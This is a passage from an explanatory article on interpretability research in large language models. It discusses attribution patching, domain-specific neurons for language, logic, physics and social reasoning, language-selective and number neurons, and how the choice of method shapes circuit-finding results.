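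"Sentence-selective units" would be a better name for what the localizer finds, because it describes the measurement without implying that the units do nothing else. Setting these units to zero makes the model incoherent, and that ablation result can be stated separately.

One useful prediction from the brain comparison is that a model without its language network should still be able to do arithmetic, as people with severe aphasia often can. A fair test would use sums written only in digits, set each language-network unit to its own average activation, and compare the damage with that from doing the same to other units in the same layers whose activations are normally just as large. AlKhamissi has suggested another version, in which a damaged model that accepts images would have to identify objects or solve problems presented visually.

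*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect a positive result. It selected MLP neurons by attribution patching instead of a localizer, and found that removing language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. But these are not the units the localizer found, so the result can't be attributed to those units.

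## Separate neurons for language, logic, physics and social reasoning

The localizer experiments found units that language models need for language, but they mostly failed to find separate units for mathematics or for reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues at MIT used a different method and report that six large models use largely different neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They also found neurons for all four in the same layers, so their result supports the idea that models have specialised parts, but not that each layer has its own function.

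### Four domains taken from the brain

The researchers took their four domains from networks that neuroscientists have described in people, and assembled 46 tasks:

| Domain | Brain network | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Language | 8 | "The actresses" needs "stand"; "The actress" needs "stands" |
| Formal reasoning | Multiple demand | 20 | 132 − 129 is 3; 130 − 129 is 1 |
| Physical reasoning | Intuitive physics | 9 | A brick is easier to stack than a bottle; a bottle is harder |
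| Social reasoning | Theory of mind | 9 | Ali won and feels joyful; Ali lost and feels sad |

Each example is a minimal pair, meaning two versions of a problem that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. The formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short computer programs.

The models come from four families and have 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs on which it got both versions right, and dropped any task on which it did so for fewer than 60% of the pairs. Random guessing would get both versions right for 25% of pairs.

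### Scoring a neuron

Activation patching directly tests whether a neuron matters for subject-verb agreement. A researcher runs the model on "The keys on the table", replaces the neuron's activation with its value from "The key on the table", and measures how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" falls. Each neuron needs a separate run, and these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons in their MLPs.

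Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once, much as Hanna and colleagues estimated the contributions of connections:

attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every neuron. Here are three invented neurons:

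| | Activation on "keys" | Activation on "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Neuron B | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| Neuron C | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Neuron A scores highest because it both distinguishes the two nouns and affects the verb. Neuron C strongly affects the verb but hardly distinguishes the nouns. Neuron B distinguishes the nouns best but hardly affects the verb. A localizer could easily select B, because it measures only differences in activation.

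The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation. Suppose the preference for "are" stops falling once neuron A's activation drops below 2. Lowering the activation from 3 to 1 then has a true effect of 0.2, half the estimate. When Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored the connections of a small model in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the estimates were about twice the true effects on average and only weakly related to them (R² = 0.27). The method can also miss parts that matter. *AtP* (2024) describes cases in which large positive and negative effects cancel, leaving a score near zero.

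*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect. Their correction for curvature helped much less with the kind of neuron activation that Han's group scored, reducing the error by only 2% to 7%. Zhang and Wang think the reduction was small because these activations behave almost linearly, but the correction could instead be missing most of the error.

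Han's group also intervened on the highest-scoring neurons. Without this step, these errors would be a serious problem. The interventions show whether those neurons matter, but they don't identify other important neurons that scored low.

### Overlap and damage

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model. On average, two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of the neurons in their two sets combined, compared with 3.0% for two tasks in different domains.

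With sets of 2,000 neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 457, so more than three quarters of each task's top neurons are not shared with the other. An overlap of 3.0% means about 117 shared neurons. Two random sets would share about two, so the domains overlap far more than they would by chance.

The researchers also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four clusters by their overlaps. The clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. This is good agreement, but the researchers chose the number of clusters beforehand, so it doesn't show whether five or six clusters, perhaps with arithmetic separate from code, would have described the neurons better.

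To test for causal effects, the researchers selected neurons on one task and disturbed them during another. For example, they might pick the top neurons for subject-verb agreement, give the model "Some customers know these", and set those neurons to the values they would have had if the last word had been "this". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

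| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The evidence for separate neurons is weakest for social reasoning. Disturbing social neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, which was not significantly different from the effect on other domains (p = 0.074). The overlap in neurons between social tasks was significant, so the case for separate social neurons depends more on that overlap than on the effects of disturbing them.

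The overall figure of 25.9 mainly reflects formal reasoning, because the 20 formal tasks account for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Weighting each domain equally lowers the average to 19.1.

The size of the losses also depends on what replaces the neurons' activity. A value taken from the alternative version pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers instead gave each neuron in Qwen2.5-32B its average value, the losses within each domain were much smaller:

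| Domain | Value from the alternative version | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 |
| Formal | 32.9 | 8.0 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.9 |

Using averages lowered scores on tasks in other domains by about 0.6 points, so the damage was still selective. But the model mostly withstood this damage, and averages are the closer equivalent of a lesion, because a stroke destroys tissue and doesn't feed the brain signals from a different question.

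### Four kinds of neuron in the same layers

Most of the top neurons for all four domains were in the same mid-to-late layers, but the neurons were largely different for each domain. Only language neurons were also common in the early layers.

Layers are hard to name after functions because a single late-middle layer can contain neurons for language (such as plural nouns), logic (long division), physics (floating objects) and social reasoning (hurt feelings). Calling such a layer "reasoning cortex" would leave out its language neurons and treat three largely separate groups of reasoning neurons as one. If the neurons are as mixed as they appear, removing the whole layer should harm all four domains, and only a lesion that targets specific neurons within it could harm just one.

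Han and colleagues think the early language neurons show a processing hierarchy, in which the model processes the language of a problem before reasoning about it. Their measurement may have produced some of this pattern, because they scored neurons only at the last token before the answer. In "132 − 129 =", that token is the equals sign, which is the same in both versions. An early neuron there can respond to the changed number only if attention has already carried information about that number to the equals sign. In "The actresses", the changed word comes last, so an early neuron that detects plurals can respond immediately. The changed word also comes last in the examples for two other language tasks.

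For the same reason, the researchers would have missed physical or social processing at earlier tokens. A model might work out that charcoal is dark and rough in an early layer at the word "charcoal", and nothing at the final token would show where that happened. Scoring every token would help settle this, and so would moving the changed word away from the end, as in "The actresses in the play".

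### Shared words, shared answers and GPT-2

Tasks in one domain tend to use similar words, which could make them share neurons even if they require different reasoning. To check this, the researchers clustered the tasks again by the similarity of their prompts. A modern sentence encoder gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, an older set of word vectors 0.36, and a simple comparison of word counts 0.12, all well below the 0.78 for neurons. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they accounted for prompt similarity. This effect was 0.14 standard deviations with the sentence encoder and 0.38 to 0.47 with the cruder measures, so similar meanings may explain a good part of the effect. But sums written in digits and sums written out in words used many of the same neurons, which shared vocabulary can't easily explain.

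These controls all compare prompts rather than answers. Lad and colleagues found that the late layers of language models contain neurons that promote particular words. A neuron that promotes words for feelings could rank highly on several of the emotion tasks without helping to infer what anyone feels. The researchers could test this by rewriting logical, physical and social problems so that every answer is "yes" or "no". If the neurons still separated by domain, the answer words could not be the reason.

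The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It got both versions right on 77% of language pairs but on only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs. The three reasoning scores are below chance because GPT-2 usually chose the same answer for both versions. Its neurons divided only weakly by domain, almost entirely because language separated from the rest, and the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another.

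The tasks and the method therefore don't produce four groups in every model. But attribution patching measures how a model responds to the change between two versions, and GPT-2 barely responded to the change in the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 would have shown no groups whether the groups in larger models come from reasoning or from answer words. It is also roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so one of the large models early in its training would be a closer comparison.

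### Beyond the top 0.1%

The separation depends on how many neurons the researchers count. The overlaps below are averages over the six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Loss within domain | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
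| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

When each set contains 5% of neurons, tasks in the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as tasks in different domains. Larger sets overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues point out, but two random sets of this size would overlap by about 2.6%, so most of the 10.2% overlap is real sharing.

Neurons beyond the top 0.1% also contribute to the tasks, since disturbing the top 5% more than doubles the loss within a domain. The models seem to have a small number of highly specialised neurons and many more that contribute to several domains. This is strong evidence for functional specialisation but weaker evidence for modularity, since damaging all the neurons one domain depends on would probably harm the others too.

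The overlap figures would be easier to interpret alongside the overlap between neurons selected from two halves of the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated a search for circuits on resampled data from the same task and found an average overlap of only 0.56. If neurons selected from two halves of one task also overlapped only partly, the 12.9% overlap between different tasks would be more substantial than it looks.

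### Is this organisation brain-like?

The researchers assigned tasks to domains according to what neuroscientists generally believe about each brain network, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested against activity in human brains. *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026) reports direct evidence from patients with aphasia for the boundary between language and logic. The division in the models is also sharpest for language.

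The match is less clear for formal reasoning. The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of difficult task, so a close counterpart in a model should contribute to hard physical and social problems as well as to arithmetic. But the formal neurons in these models are fairly selective: disabling them lowers scores by 32.0 points on formal tasks and 3.0 points in other domains. Researchers could look for a closer counterpart by varying difficulty within each domain and checking whether the same neurons become important for hard problems in all four.

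Small networks also use separate parts for tasks that need different computations, so this separation alone does not show that a network is organised like a brain. Comparing models with the brain is more informative when the brain groups tasks in an unexpected way. For example, computer code looks like language, but people understand it mainly with the multiple demand network. In the models, code likewise shares neurons with mathematics. However, some of the code tasks are arithmetic, such as multiplying a number by 4 and adding 3, so almost any network would group them with mathematics.

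Han and colleagues argue that if brains and language models both separate these domains, the separation may be a good solution for any intelligent system. Similarly, bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, which suggests that it is a good solution to a problem they share. They suggest that separating the domains stops different computations from interfering with one another, both while the system is working and while it is learning. Brains also save energy by using few neurons at a time, but training doesn't penalise a language model for having many active neurons, so saving energy can't be the only possible cause of specialisation.

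The argument about energy is convincing, but language models are less independent of human brains than bats are of whales. They learn from text by people, who already write differently about feelings, falling objects and equations. Training similar networks on data that divides subjects differently would show how much of the pattern comes from the text.

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* grouped the parts of language models by the skills they support, and found that the groups partly resembled the more distributed organisation of bird and small-mammal brains. The study doesn't contradict Han's, because it used different units and measures, but it does show that "brain-like" is a vague description unless it specifies which brain and which property.

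### Neurons for Chinese and English

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an audit by Yuqi Wu, Shengming Zhao and Jie Chen, tested how far several supposed parallels with the brain depend on how they are measured. It covered 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers looked for neurons that specialise in Chinese or English, set the top ones to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language.

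Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the average token fell by a factor of about 44,000 in a Chinese sentence and by a factor of less than two in an English one. But removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five models, so Wu and colleagues count only those five as showing a full double dissociation.

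They also calculated an interaction, which adds together the selectivity of both lesions. It was positive in all 17 models. This invented example shows how the two results can differ:

| Neurons removed | Damage to Chinese | Damage to English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-selective | 10 | 1 |
| English-selective | 5 | 3 |

The Chinese lesion hurts Chinese by 9 more than English, but the English lesion also hurts Chinese more, by 2. The model therefore fails the test for a full double dissociation, even though the interaction is 9 − 2 = 7 and each lesion hurts its own language more than the other lesion does. A model whose Chinese is more fragile than its English could produce these numbers.

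Some of the 12 failures may therefore reflect the fragility of Chinese rather than a lack of specialised English neurons. But a positive interaction doesn't guarantee the right pattern in both columns, so the audit would be more informative if it reported each column separately.

The method of choosing neurons also changed the result. The researchers first ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which is like attribution patching with zero as the alternative activation. They then reselected the neurons in nine models by how much more strongly each one fired for one language than for the other. With this method, Chinese and English selectivity were each significant in seven of the nine models, so the earlier difference between the languages had largely come from the first ranking.

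Neither ranking is simply wrong, since one is meant to find neurons that affect predictions and the other to find neurons that respond to a language. Other researchers select neurons by how often they are active in each language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the selection method also affects which value should replace a neuron's activation in a lesion. Zero is a natural replacement if a neuron counts as active whenever its activation is above zero, whereas a method based on the size of activations calls for a typical value from other languages.

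Han and colleagues avoided some of the problems the audit found. They tested neurons on tasks that were not used to select them, and they varied both the number of neurons and the replacement values. But they did not try a different method of ranking neurons, and the ranking method was the choice that changed the language results most. No one appears to have published a reply to either paper yet.

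### The shape of number neurons

The audit includes an even simpler example in which selection decided the result. Neuroscientists have found brain cells that respond most strongly to one number and less to numbers on either side, giving a bell-shaped curve. Wu and colleagues looked for such neurons in language models by giving each model sentences like "The number is 17" for every number from 1 to 40.

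When they ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, the activity of every top neuron rose or fell steadily as the numbers increased, and none had a bell-shaped curve. The ranking made this result inevitable. Suppose one neuron responds to the numbers 1 to 5 with activations of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and another with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first has a correlation of exactly 0 with the number, although it responds most strongly to 3, while the second has a correlation of 1.

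The researchers then ranked neurons by how well a flexible curve fit their activity. Every model had neurons whose activity followed a bell-shaped curve. These made up as much as 43% of the top 30 in one Llama model, but were rare or absent from the top 30 in the Qwen models. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, many kept a similar curve when the number was written as a word, such as "seventeen", so they weren't responding only to particular digits.

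One parallel did hold in all 17 models. A probe could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the model's activity at the city's name, with R² between 0.43 and 0.68. Wu and colleagues attribute this consistency to the test involving no selection of neurons and no intervention. Without an intervention, though, the test can't show that the models use this information.

### Early or late, depending on the settings

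The choice of method can also change which layers appear responsible for a behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Mahale searched for the circuit that completes these sentences using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published methods, and recorded where each circuit was concentrated.

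Of the 7,561 combinations that yielded a circuit, 48% placed it mainly in early layers, 44% in late layers and 9% in the middle. Large circuits were mostly placed in early layers and small ones in late layers, so a researcher could change the conclusion from late to early by keeping more connections. Even among circuits of the same size, two analyses disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. This suggests that the searches detected some real structure, but too little to establish where the model does this task.

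Mahale studied one small model and one task, so the problem may be less severe in larger models. Han's group tested the separation between domains by varying the number of neurons, and depth could be tested the same way. If the neurons for all four domains stayed in the mid-to-late layers when researchers changed the threshold, changed the ranking method and used scores from every token, their location would be much less likely to be an artifact of the method.
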